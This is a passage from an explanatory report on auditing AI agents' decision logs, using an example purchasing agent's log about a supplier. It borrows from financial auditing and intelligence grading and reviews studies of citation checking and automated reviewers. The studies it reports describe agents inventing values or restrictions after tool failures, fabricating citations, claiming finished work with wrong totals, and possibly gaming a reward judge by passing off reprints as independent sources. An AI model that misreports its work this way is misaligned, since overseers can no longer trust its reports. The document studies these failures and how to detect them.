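2. Ask an open question. "How much does Northmere owe you, and how much of that is overdue?" is better than "Please confirm that nothing is overdue", because people sometimes agree to a figure without checking it. Auditors call the open version a *blank form*. Fewer people answer it, since it takes more work.
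3. Send the request directly to the merchant and receive the answer directly. If the reply goes to Northmere, which forwards it, the auditor asks the merchant to send it again.
4. Look for signs that someone has intercepted or altered the reply, such as an unfamiliar address, a missing signature or no trace of the original request.

Many of these letters go unanswered, so the auditor first follows up. A merchant's assurance by phone isn't enough, because both standards require a written answer. If none arrives, the auditor uses *alternative procedures*. For money that customers owe a company, these include matching later payments to invoices or examining shipping documents. For cash in a bank, the auditor can view the account on the bank's own secure website.

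Silence does not count as agreement. Auditors may send a *negative* request, which asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, but the PCAOB does not accept such requests as sufficient evidence by themselves. ISA 505 accepts them on that basis only when the risk is low, the company's controls work, there are many small, similar items, the auditor expects very few errors, and nothing suggests that recipients will ignore the request.

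In other cases, the auditor may not substitute weaker evidence for a written reply. If the auditor has decided that a reply is necessary and none comes, ISA 505 requires the auditor to consider what this means for the audit opinion.

A decision log could follow the same pattern. A later reader would learn much more from "Asked two suppliers on 3 May, reminded them on 17 May, no reply; found no court judgments for debt" than from "no overdue accounts". The claim that there are no overdue accounts would remain unconfirmed, but the missing replies would not be evidence that it is false.

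### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have to use reports that they can rarely confirm by mail. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a system for grading them, now known as the *Admiralty code*, which NATO still uses. The system uses a letter to grade the source's reliability and a number to grade the credibility of each report's information.

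| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Suppose a trade journalist who is usually right reports that Northmere's second plant has opened. If the report is plausible but nobody else has mentioned the opening, it might be rated B3. If a council inspector visited the following week and found an empty shell, the rating would drop to B5, although the journalist is as reliable as before. An anonymous forum post that matches the inspector's findings could be rated F1. Rating the source and the report separately is meant to keep readers from treating a report as confirmed because its source has a good reputation, or dismissing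 a true report because its source has a poor one.

People find it hard to keep the two grades apart, according to earlier research reviewed by Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). In 1968, Baker and colleagues found that the people who assign the codes mostly choose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. In 1975, Samet asked US army captains to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given reports with different codes, and separately to put a probability on each code. In about a third of cases, a captain's two sets of answers contradicted each other or left the order of the codes unclear.

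Kelly and colleagues then asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and 175 people with no such training, to rate the accuracy and usefulness of coded reports. Everyone rated the same codes twice, and their ratings were more consistent when the two grades were at the same level (A1 or E5) than when they conflicted (A5 or E1). Conflicting pairs are the reason for having two grades, so the system works least well in the cases where it should be most useful. Part of the inconsistency may come from inexperience, since only 62% of the analysts said they knew the scales.

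The code's separation is worth copying in a decision log, but its letters probably aren't. "Confirmed by the council's inspection record of 14 March" is longer than "1", but it lets a reader check whether the confirming source is really a different source. The code has a grade for confirmation by other sources but no procedure for establishing that those sources are separate.

### Independence by origin

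Two sources are independent for a given claim if their evidence for it was gathered separately, for example through two visits, two measurements or two sets of records. They are not independent if one copied the other or both copied a third, even if they have different publishers.

Suppose Northmere issues a press release about the opening of its second plant in March, and five news sites print it without checking. An agent that cites all five still has only one source for the opening, which is Northmere itself.

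Take even odds that the plant opened in March, before any evidence comes in. Suppose a company in Northmere's position would issue this release with probability 0.8 if the plant had opened and 0.2 if it had not, perhaps because building work had run late and nobody had updated the text. The release is then four times as likely if the claim is true. Writing $r$ for the release and $a$ for the five articles,

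$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid r, a)}{P(\text{false} \mid r, a)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{true})}{P(r \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(a \mid r, \text{true})}{P(a \mid r, \text{false})} = 1 \times 4 \times 1.$$

The last factor is 1 because the sites print whatever the release contains, whether or not it is true. The odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and would be the same with one article or fifty. An agent that treated the five articles as independent sources would multiply by four for each one and get $4^5 = 1{,}024$ to 1, a probability of more than 99.9%.

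A council inspector's record would come from a second origin. If such a record is, say, ten times as likely to exist when the plant is open, it raises the odds to 40 to 1, or about 98%, a larger increase than any number of reprints could produce.

In practice, an editor may have phoned Northmere, or been ready to drop the story if it looked doubtful, and then the last factor is a little above 1. Independence can also differ between claims in the same article. A reporter who toured the plant is an independent source for its opening, but if the figure of 60 new jobs came from the press release, the article adds no evidence for that figure beyond the release.

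Fetching a page again doesn't help either. If the reviewer requests the newspaper article and finds the same sentence, this confirms that the article exists and that the agent quoted it correctly. But the article would contain that sentence whether or not the plant had opened, so finding it again doesn't change the odds that the plant opened. A second fetch is very useful if the newspaper has since printed a correction, because it then returns new information. Searching for the article with a different search engine has the same limit as fetching it again. Asking another AI model what it remembers about Northmere may also have this limit, because the model may have learned it from the same press release.

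### A six-layer test for search agents

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, turned independence by origin into a test that a program can run. They call the ultimate origin of a source's support for a claim its *evidence root*. They start with four agents that all correctly answer "1945" and so get full marks on a test of the final answer. The first cites two sources with separate roots, the second cites three sources with the same root, the third ignores a conflicting document that it retrieved, and the fourth cites the conflicting document as support.

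Their scheme has six layers. A judge, usually a language model, receives the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, and stops at the first layer the answer fails. The grade is the number of that layer, or 7 if the answer passes every layer it reaches. The researchers applied an early version to 256 runs of Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had already passed a check of the final answer.

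| Layer | What the answer must do | Runs that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing document on the right topic for its main claim | 23 |
| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim | 4 |
| 3 | Cite sources with at least two evidence roots | 85 |
| 4 | Acknowledge any real conflict among the documents | 32 |
| 5 | State a consensus without distorting it, or specify which source takes which side | 25 |
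| 6 | Weigh the sources sensibly by authority, date and consistency | 2 |
| | Passed every layer | 85 |

So a third of these correct answers cited several addresses that all traced back to one origin. Among the 229 answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share was 37%. The figure comes from one service, with mainly Chinese data, and Zhao and colleagues warn against applying it elsewhere.

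For the third layer, the judge's instructions list what makes sources dependent: reposts, a shared press release or news agency report, a paraphrase with no fact-gathering of its own, several channels of one organisation, or several queries to one dataset. The signs are near-identical wording, identical figures, and phrases such as "according to the company". A summary of what "multiple outlets report" has no root of its own, but two reporters who covered the same event separately count as two roots. If the judge counted websites instead of roots, nearly every answer would pass and this layer would be useless.

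An answer with weaker evidence can receive a higher grade. For example, an answer that cites only the company register for Northmere's status fails at layer 2, while one that cites five copies of a press release reaches layer 3 and is graded higher, even though an auditor would prefer the register. The scheme also checks answers only against the documents the agent retrieved, so an answer that cites two separate sources can receive a 7 even if both are mistaken.

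Decision logs could adopt a rule from the sixth layer, under which an answer passes if it says the evidence is too weak to settle a conflict, names what is missing and draws no confident conclusion.

Failures at the deeper layers were rare, so the researchers built a test set of 1,160 runs to cover them. They took real questions and search results, added a document where needed, such as an independent or contradictory report, and rewrote the answer so that it would either fail at a chosen layer or pass every layer it reached. Three AI models and human experts vetted the results. Initially, a crude rule based on length, date format and clean text caught 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms, so a judge could have learned to recognise them instead of tracing origins. After the researchers copied the formatting of the surrounding documents, the rule caught none of them.

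A small model with 4 billion parameters gave the right grade in 38.3% of these runs before training and 83.9% after it. The best of the larger, untrained models reached 86.6% but generated more than six times as much text per judgement.

The researchers then used the small judge to train a search agent, rewarding it for higher grades. The agent could not search again, only write a better answer from the documents it already had. On 512 questions, its average grade from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The breakdown shows where the gain came from:

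| Grade | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no valid citation) | 186 | 20 |
| 2 (one source) | 42 | 4 |
| 3 (one evidence root) | 123 | 172 |
| 4 (conflict missed) | 63 | 110 |
| 5 or 6 | 73 | 156 |
| 7 (passed) | 25 | 50 |

Much of the improvement came from the agent learning to cite anything at all. Independence improved less. Among answers that reached layer 3, the share with only one root fell from 43% to 35%. Some of those failures were unavoidable, because an answer can't honestly get past layer 3 if all the supporting documents in the search results share a root. This kind of reward also gives an agent a reason to present reprints as separate sources whenever that might fool the judge, a risk Zhao and colleagues recognise.

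### When the agent and its checker read the same message

Evidence can also share an origin inside a company's own software. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a digitised archive of 17,807 historical documents, used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The assistant's tools worked correctly, but the messages describing their results to the model omitted information. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772, but the tool fetched 20 and its message began "Found 20 document(s)". The agent had no other way to find out about the remaining 4,752.

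Jeffries tested four kinds of omission with 40 cases. Each case had two versions of the tool's message, one misleading and one that stated the missing facts. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1,200 answers, each based on one of the two versions. The table shows the share of answers with a false or unsupportable claim, excluding eight cases that Jeffries used to refine the grading.

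| What the misleading message left out | Misleading message | Clear message |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had searched only part of the text | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was cut short | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The last row resembles the case of the PubMed numbers that led to the wrong paper. The archive numbers its documents and page scans separately, but all but two document numbers are also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent in real use had cited a document number as a scan number, so its reference worked but led to the wrong item. Better labels barely helped, and Jeffries concludes that the software itself has to reject identifiers of the wrong type.

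The clear messages also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word is absent from a document. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole repair and can't separate the effect of the added facts from that of the added instructions. Jeffries chose the cases because the messages were known to be faulty, so the percentages don't show how common such faults are.

Three models also acted as checkers. Each received a tool message and a false answer, for example that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920, and had to decide whether the message supported the answer. For the first three kinds of omission, the checkers accepted the false answers all 90 times when the message was misleading and rejected the same answers all 90 times when it was clear. A checker that reads only what the agent read has no independent evidence, however careful it is. Adding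 a second checker would not help, just as the two AI readers of the bank logs sometimes agreed on findings that their evidence did not support.

Jeffries tested whether the fault lies in the checkers or in what they receive, using 46 false answers that agents had written from misleading messages. The test varied both the question put to the checkers and whether they also received the true facts, such as the real number of matches. Two checkers judged each answer, giving 92 verdicts per combination. The table shows how often they accepted the false answer.

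| Question | Tool message only | With the true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 (96%) | 56 of 92 (61%) |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 (98%) | 0 of 92 (0%) |

Asking the checkers about correctness made no difference when they had no outside facts. Providing the facts alone helped only partly, probably because a checker judging whether the tool's message supports an answer can reasonably ignore anything outside that message. Making both changes eliminated the errors, but all 46 answers were false, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well. The control shows that these models can use outside facts to reject a false answer, but it doesn't measure how often they would reject a true one.

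Someone also has to obtain the outside facts. Jeffries could supply the real totals because he had access to the archive's database and code, which neither the agents nor the checkers had. A signed receipt would not have revealed the problem, since the software would have signed the same "Found 20 document(s)" message. Similarly, AS 1105 requires an auditor using information produced by the company to test whether it is accurate and *complete*, or to test the controls meant to ensure that.

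For an agent, this means comparing what each tool does with the message it returns to the model. Jeffries wrote a short prompt for having a coding agent make this comparison. In the archive's software, two coding agents each found both remaining known faults, and together they reported twelve more. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, a check using the prompt found a tool that reported older messages as "not found" when it had searched only recent ones. The Northmere log's "no overdue accounts" could come from a tool with the same kind of fault.

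### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

Much of the auditor's method applies unchanged to logs. A reviewer should get evidence directly, test for omissions as well as false entries, not treat silence as agreement, and spend the most effort where a mistake would do the most harm. The first difference is in what "independent" means.

In an audit, the company under examination is usually also the party with a reason to exaggerate, so evidence from outside it is more reliable. In the Northmere case, the party under examination is the buyer's agent, which wrote the log, while the party with a reason to exaggerate is Northmere, which wants the credit. A newspaper article may contain only Northmere's own words, even though it is independent of the agent and looks like good external evidence by the auditor's general rule. A reviewer of a log therefore has to check that a source is independent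 of both the agent and whoever benefits if the claim is believed.

Auditors can also expect cooperation that a buyer can't. XRB notes that some outside parties will reply only if the company's management has authorised them to. A company that wants a clean audit opinion has good reason to authorise a reply, and if it refuses, the auditor must ask why and consider whether the company is hiding fraud. Northmere's bank has no such reason to answer a buyer's letter, and the buyer could infer very little from its silence.

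Agents' logs contain many claims that no outside party can confirm. A bank can confirm an account balance, but nobody can do the same for "Northmere seems to be expanding" or for an agent's forecast of next year's steel price. A reviewer can still confirm the facts behind such a claim and judge the reasoning.

*Reperformance*, in which an auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff carried out, is a weaker check on agents than it looks. Two people who count the same stock will often make different mistakes, but a second run of the same model with the same tools may well repeat the first run's mistake. In Jeffries's experiment, the agents made the same mistake in all 120 answers when the message overstated how much text the tool had searched. To count as independent, the second run must at least get the facts in a different way.

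The largest difference is the purpose of the result. An auditor judges a set of accounts as a whole and aims for *reasonable assurance* that they contain no serious misstatement. Small errors can remain, so testing a sample of invoices is often enough. A company that wants to know whether its purchasing agent is generally reliable can likewise confirm the claims in a random sample of decisions. But finding that 98% of the agent's claims were sound doesn't help a supplier that the agent turned down because of a false report of unpaid debts. To help that supplier, somebody has to check the specific claim that led to the rejection.

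## How should the separate checks be combined into one classification?

Someone investigating why an agent rejected a supplier may have five findings about a single citation: whether the source exists, whether the agent accessed it, whether the log binds the citation to a particular passage, whether that passage supports the claim, and whether independent evidence confirms the claim. Some of these findings can be favorable and others unfavorable, but the supplier will probably ask only whether the citation was good.

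None of the published schemes described above covers all five checks, so the procedure below combines them. The existence check comes from research on invented references, the access and binding checks from work on traces and receipts, the support check from attribution research, and the independent confirmation check from auditing. Several schemes also allow for cases that cannot be decided yet. *SemanticCite* (2025), a system that checks citations against the full text of their sources, has an "uncertain" class for cases with too little evidence to decide. CiteTracer's "potential" group and the justified abstentions in the bank experiment serve the same purpose.

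### Five checks and four rules

| Check | Yes | No | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Somebody has found the source or an official record of it | A complete register has no such record, or the supposed author denies having written it | A search of an incomplete database found nothing |
| Access | A tool delivered the cited passage before the decision | A complete trace contains no such delivery | The trace is missing or has gaps |
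| Binding | The citation leads to one record and passage | The citation leads to no record | The table of labels is missing |
| Support | The passage states or entails the claim | A reviewer has read the passage, and it does not | Nobody can read the passage, or reviewers disagree |
| Independent confirmation | Evidence with a separate origin agrees with the claim | Such evidence contradicts the claim | Nobody has looked, or a search found nothing |

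A "no" to the first check needs positive evidence, although *CiteAudit* treats a failed search as enough. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is more cautious and classifies a court case missing from CourtListener as unverifiable. The cautious rule suits decision logs better because agents cite many sources that no complete register covers.

The binding check has to come before the support check, as in the bank experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale in papers written by AI research agents. These agents' experiments can leave thousands of result entries, many with the same value for different quantities.

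Four rules, applied in order, turn the first four answers into a label for the citation:

1. If the source does not exist, the citation is *fabricated*.
2. If the source exists and the citation leads to a passage that does not support the claim, the citation is *misattributed*, whether or not the agent opened the source.
3. If all four answers are yes, the citation is *grounded*.
4. In every other case, the citation is *unverified*.

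The fifth answer is about the claim. If it is yes, the claim is *independently confirmed*, whatever label the citation has. For example, the legal principles in the Crown Prosecution Service's record could be sound even though *R v J* does not exist.

A statement about the agent's own acts, such as "I reviewed all three sources", needs only the access check. If the answer is no, the reported act is fabricated.

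These rules fit one case badly. If the source is real and supports the claim, but a complete trace shows that the agent never opened it, the access check has failed, whereas "unverified" usually means that a check is missing or inconclusive. "Unverified" is still the best label, because "fabricated" would suggest that the source is invented and "misattributed" that it doesn't support the claim. The agent's basis for the claim is also unverified, since nothing in the log shows where the agent got it.

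### The supplier entry and the hard cases

In the table, a question mark means "undetermined". The first four rows assume that a reviewer of the Northmere log has the complete trace, the table of labels and all three sources.

| Case | Exists | Accessed | Bound | Supports | Confirmed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northmere is active (register entry with the status "active") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Grounded |
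| Northmere has no overdue accounts (the same entry, which does not cover trade debts) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Misattributed |
| Northmere opened a second plant in March (article that only announces the plan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Misattributed |
| The auditors found no material weakness (on page 12, but the agent received only pages 1 to 10) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Unverified |
| A real source that the agent never opened happens to support a true claim | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unverified; claim independently confirmed |
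| An invented source accompanies a true claim | No | No | No | No | Yes | Fabricated; claim independently confirmed |
| A page changed after access, and the trace holds the old text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Grounded as of the date of access |
| A page changed after access, and the trace holds only a hash of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Unverified |
| A report is behind a paywall, and both agent and reviewer received only its summary | Yes | No | Yes | ? | ? | Unverified |
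| A register search failed, and the log reports a success | Yes | No | No | ? | ? | Citation unverified; reported access fabricated |
| The log puts the agent's own inference in quotation marks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Misattributed as a quotation |

The statement "I reviewed all three sources" is fabricated if "reviewed" means "received in full", because the agent received only 10 of the audit report's 34 pages.

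**Changed pages.** If a cited page has changed, a reviewer should test support against the version the agent received. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions about Thai law, similarly compares two versions of each cited section of a statute, from the date of the court's decision and from 1 September 2026, and marks the section unchanged, amended or repealed. In a decision log, a later version may be new evidence about the claim, for example if a newspaper has printed a correction, but it doesn't change the citation's label.

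Reviewers often meet paywalled sources. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks the references in scientific manuscripts, cannot retrieve about 42% of them because of paywalls or missing identifiers. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a literature review, handles such sources sensibly. Where the reviewers had read only an abstract, they reported what the abstract states and said that they had read only that. If the Northmere agent had written "according to its summary, the report found no material weakness", the citation would lead to text that the agent had received, and the citation could be grounded.

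A paywall or a blocking page can also look like a successful fetch. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 4,795 web pages cited in an earlier collection of answers. Just over half returned the status code 200, which means success, but by an automatic classification, 23.2% of those responses lacked the page's main content. So a reviewer has to base the access check on the delivered text, not the status code.

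In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances in fictional company systems, and made every lookup return something unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented a value that the result could not support or blamed a restriction that did not exist. The rate was zero when the tool returned an error, and 45.3% when it returned the status "ok" with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

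Results that broke off early caused little trouble in that experiment (3.5%). In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), by contrast, partial results were the worst kind of fault, and 38.3% of those runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The difference is probably due to what the partial results still contained. Sethi and colleagues cut their results off before the requested value. In the other study, one agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported $32,000 as the revenue "across all rows", but the correct total was $48,750.

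**Inferences as quotations.** *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to mark whether each sentence of an answer quotes, compresses or draws an inference from its source. The distinction matters here because quotation marks add a claim about the source's wording. Suppose page 12 reads "we tested 40 batches and recorded no exceptions", and the log states that the auditors "found no material weakness". The page may support this as an inference, but it doesn't contain the words. A reviewer should label the claim about the wording and the claim about the controls separately.

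The last check is confirmation, which software can do reliably only when copied pages have nearly the same wording. Maxwell's Epistemic Guard merges such pages before it counts sources. In a test with groups of copied pages, it recognised every group when about 15% of the wording had been edited, 40% of the groups when about 30% had been edited, and none when the sentences had been restructured. A press release rewritten with new sentence structures would therefore count as a second source.

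### One label or several fields

The labels can form a single scale, from fabricated through misattributed, unverified and grounded to independently confirmed, or the five answers can be stored in separate fields. The choice depends on what the audit is for. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about that purpose.

They argue that once agents can write research reports in minutes, checking the reports becomes the bottleneck. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the output, the cited sources and a *provenance graph*. This graph records the links from sources through reasoning steps to claims. They propose four measures. Here, $C$ is the set of claims and $P$ is the set of pairs in which a claim $c$ cites a source $s$.

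- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reviewer can trace all the way back to sources:
$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{claims with a complete path}}{|C|}.$$
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source entails the claim. A model gives each pair a score $v(c,s)$ from 0 to 1, and the citation passes if the score is above a threshold $\tau$:
$$\text{soundness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(c,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[v(c,s) > \tau\big].$$
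- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

In the paper's worked example, an agent answers a question about retrieval-augmented generation with three claims from four sources. Only one claim has a complete path (coverage 0.33), one of four citations passes (soundness 0.25), and the agent reports neither of two conflicts (transparency 0). An agent that records its reasoning scores 1 on all three measures. The example illustrates the measures but doesn't test them, and it doesn't quite follow the paper's formula for transparency. The formula counts conflicts between two sources, but both conflicts in the example are between a source and a claim.

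The Northmere log contains four claims, each with one citation. If a complete path means that a reviewer can follow the claim back to text the agent received, three of the four claims have a complete path, so coverage is 0.75. Two of the four citations lead to passages that support their claims, so soundness is 0.5. Transparency is undefined because the sources contain no known conflict, so the formula would divide by zero.

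The claim about overdue accounts counts towards coverage but not soundness, and the claim about quality controls does the reverse. A single scale has to rank one of these citations lower for every reader, but which one is worse depends on what the reader needs. A buyer about to grant £40,000 of credit should worry more about the overdue accounts claim, since nothing in the register entry supports it, while a manager who wants to know whether the agent reads what it cites should worry more about the quality controls claim.

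The best argument for a single label is that it makes logs easier to audit. A log with 40 citations has 200 fields, and a busy reviewer may read none of them. With one label per citation, the reviewer can sort the log in seconds, and a company can set a simple rule, such as holding every payment that relies on a citation labeled below "grounded".

Combining the checks into one label loses information. The first four checks allow $3^4 = 81$ combinations of answers, some of which cannot occur in practice. Under the four rules, 27 combinations give "fabricated", 3 give "misattributed", 1 gives "grounded" and the remaining 50 give "unverified". A reader who has only the label "unverified" can't tell whether to look for a missing trace, buy a report or ask why the agent didn't open a page.

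Real errors also overlap. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that every one combined a main fault with others. Integrity and support also need separate fields, because a single field called "valid" would hide differences in how well the two checks work. In one test by Hu and colleagues, their program rejected all 144 damaged records, but its simple word-matching check for support accepted all 16 claims that shared enough words with their passages but didn't follow from them.

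Rasheed and colleagues also answer the objections that ordinary logs are enough and that richer records cost too much. They reply to the first that a log records what an agent did but not which evidence supports which claim. This is convincing, and the bank experiment with missing tables of labels supports it. Their reply on cost is weaker. They cite systems in which graphs made agents cheaper to run or better at their tasks, but this doesn't show that graphs save a reviewer's time, and they don't measure audit effort for any system.

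A company's software can store the five answers and compute the label from them, so that a reader sees one word and can open the answers behind it. If the software stored only the label, nobody could recover the answers from it.

The fields should also record who or what gave each answer. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph that connects an agent's conclusions with the work behind them, using two separate layers. A fixed program extracts the records of messages and tool calls for the first layer. An AI model adds links such as "supports" and "checked by" in the second, which the paper describes as an interpretation. In a decision log, a program can determine access and binding if the records are complete, but a person or model usually has to judge support.

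Explicit fields may also improve what agents write. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to mark the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and the share of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

### Does "fabricated" accuse the agent of lying?

In everyday English, "fabricating" evidence implies an intent to deceive. A log contains text and tool results, which cannot establish what an agent intended or whether it has intentions at all.

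Naboulsi's experiments show that an invented citation is weak evidence of what caused it. Twelve language models, saved at different stages of training, answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Nine had gone through *post-training*, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. When the prompt asked these nine for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Post-training may have rewarded answers that merely look well sourced, or the models may have been following an instruction they had no means of carrying out properly. Naboulsi considers both explanations possible and makes no claim about deception.

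Evidence from inside a model doesn't settle the matter either. In one small model, a simple classifier that read the model's internal values distinguished fabricated from real citations fairly well (0.89, where 0.5 is chance). Naboulsi warns that this doesn't show the model knew which citations were fake. A decision log also wouldn't contain those values.

The usual reply is to define the word by what a reviewer can observe, as the definition for decision logs does. Sethi and colleagues also classify a response by comparing it with what the tool returned, but they call their main measure the "dishonest rate", and a reader who sees only that name will think of a motive. Readers outside the company won't have the manual's definition, so in a letter to a supplier or a statement to a court, for example, it is better to state the fact: "The auditors have confirmed that they never wrote this report."

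### Keeping "unverified" from becoming a bin

"Unverified" covers 50 of the 81 combinations, so it could easily become the label for every difficult case. Wei and colleagues faced a similar problem when they adopted another team's categories for the links between sentences and sources. They dropped the category "Other", partly because it was rare and partly because they considered it an "ambiguous catch-all bucket".

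A decision log needs the label "unverified", because without it a reviewer would have to guess a citation's status. But the label can cover very different situations. Naboulsi had an AI judge recheck 6,852 citations, and it labelled 188 unverifiable. In 45 of these cases (23.9%), the judge's explanation mentioned that a website had refused access, so the label reflected how the publisher's website behaved, not whether the reference was sound. The true share may be higher, since the judge may not have mentioned every refusal.

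Each "unverified" label therefore needs the name of the missing or failed check, the reason and a date. From a label such as "Unverified: support; page 12 is behind a paywall; 2 June", the next reviewer knows what to check. If nothing more can be done, the label should record that too. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, has a separate state called "unprovable" for claims that depend on a file whose content has changed and is no longer available. It treats this state as final, not as low confidence, and stores it separately from the decision about what to do with the affected code. Without that separation, an agent might delete working code just to express doubt. Similarly, an unverified citation is a reason to look further, but not by itself a reason for the buyer to cancel Northmere's contract.

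The date matters because the checker can change as well as the source. Naboulsi's judge labelled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated but about 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. The judgements had no timestamps, so Naboulsi reconstructed their order from their positions in the output file. When the judge reassessed 500 of the same citations later, about one in six judgements changed.

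### When new evidence arrives

A label summarises the evidence available when it was assigned, so even "fabricated" can turn out to be wrong. Naboulsi checked 60 of the judge's "fabricated" verdicts by hand and found that 12 were mistaken.

A label should identify the version of the source that the reviewer read, for example by its hash, so that software can flag the label when the source changes. An expiry date alone can miss outdated labels. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) examined 18,543 current verdicts based on descriptions in a registry of tools for the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 747 (4.0%) referred to a description that the registry no longer published, but only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date. About half of the 747 were out of date from the start because the checking software had read an old copy.

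Failing to fetch a page again gives no new evidence about its content. Zhang tested whether cited pages still supported the claims they had supported in 2023. When Zhang counted every response with the code 200 as the page, 21.9% of the pages seemed to no longer support their claims. After Zhang excluded error pages, blocking pages and other unusable responses, the figure was 5.8%. Both figures depend on an AI model's judgements, but a reviewer who relabelled citations based on the first figure would have made many needless changes.

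Revisions should add to the record and leave the old entry in place, so that a later reader can see what the company knew when it acted. The history of the audit report in the Northmere log might run as follows:

- 2 June: unverified. The trace shows that the agent received only pages 1 to 10, and the reviewer has no copy of page 12.
- 9 June: unverified. The auditors have sent page 12, which supports the claim, but the trace still shows no access.
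- 20 June: grounded. A second log file, missing from the first export, shows that the agent received page 12 before the decision.
- 4 October: grounded, but independent evidence contradicts the claim. A customer's tests have found faulty fittings from the period that the auditors examined, as well as a failure in the controls that should have caught them.

The last entry changes the answer about the claim but not the citation's label, because the agent reported page 12 correctly. The buyer still has to act on the entry, and anyone who received the June version of the log needs the correction.

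## How reliable are automated reviewers of agent logs?

A person needed three entries and eighteen days to settle the citation of the audit report in the Northmere log. A company whose agents write thousands of log entries a day can't spend that long on each citation, so it will want software to do most of the checking. An automated reviewer, which may be an ordinary program, a language model or both, also makes mistakes.

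### What a program can settle by matching

A program can answer some questions about a log by comparing two pieces of text, but other questions depend on what the text means.

| Matching is enough | A person or model has to judge the meaning |
|---|---|
| Did the agent call the register tool? | Could that search have revealed an overdue account? |
| Did a tool return the report's address before the decision? | Does "reviewed" mean that the agent received the whole report? |
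| Did the request return an error? | Is the text that came back the article or a paywall notice? |
| Which record does in-3 name? | Does that record support the sentence? |
| Do the quoted words occur in the passage? | Does a paraphrase keep the passage's meaning? |

Programs should do the matching, since the lookup program that Yun and colleagues wrote for the bank logs made no errors, while the language models made some. But a match establishes only the fact that the program tested. For example, finding the audit report's address in the Northmere trace does not show that the agent received page 12.

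Proving that an agent never called a tool takes more work than proving that it did, because a program has to check every recorded call instead of finding one matching entry.

### A reviewer that has to cite its own evidence

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, combine both kinds of check in a system called Sauron. It judges a finished run against a list of criteria, such as "the agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total". The main steps are:

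1. A small model groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence.
2. For each group, a language model called the investigator searches the trace and the final state of the agent's files and data, a small piece at a time.
3. When the investigator finds something relevant, it writes a claim and gives the exact location of the evidence, for example an event number in the trace.
4. The software fetches the material at that location again. If it finds nothing there, it rejects the claim.
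5. A program checks exact claims, such as which of two events came first. Other claims go to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited material and decides whether the material fully supports the claim. It never sees the investigator's reasoning.
6. The investigator proposes a verdict, and the software accepts it only if the verified claims support it.

In one example, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replied "Done—report updated". The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon spending, but the account data in the trace added up to $1,832.48. Either figure looks plausible alone, so a reviewer has to compare the two to catch the error.

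The second fetch usually reads the saved log again rather than checking the outside world. It catches an investigator that misreports the log, but it would return a misleading tool message like "Found 20 document(s)" unchanged.

The main test used 100 runs by a personal assistant on Claude Opus 4.8. Two people had judged each run against its criteria. There were 2,586 criteria in total, and the runs failed to meet about 30% of them. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, Sauron reached an F1 score of 0.96. The best rival, Gandalf, which did not see the trace, reached 0.92. Sauron disagreed with the final human labels in 65 cases. All but three of these disagreements were over how to read the criterion. For example, Sauron failed one report for giving a billing date as "May 22" without the year.

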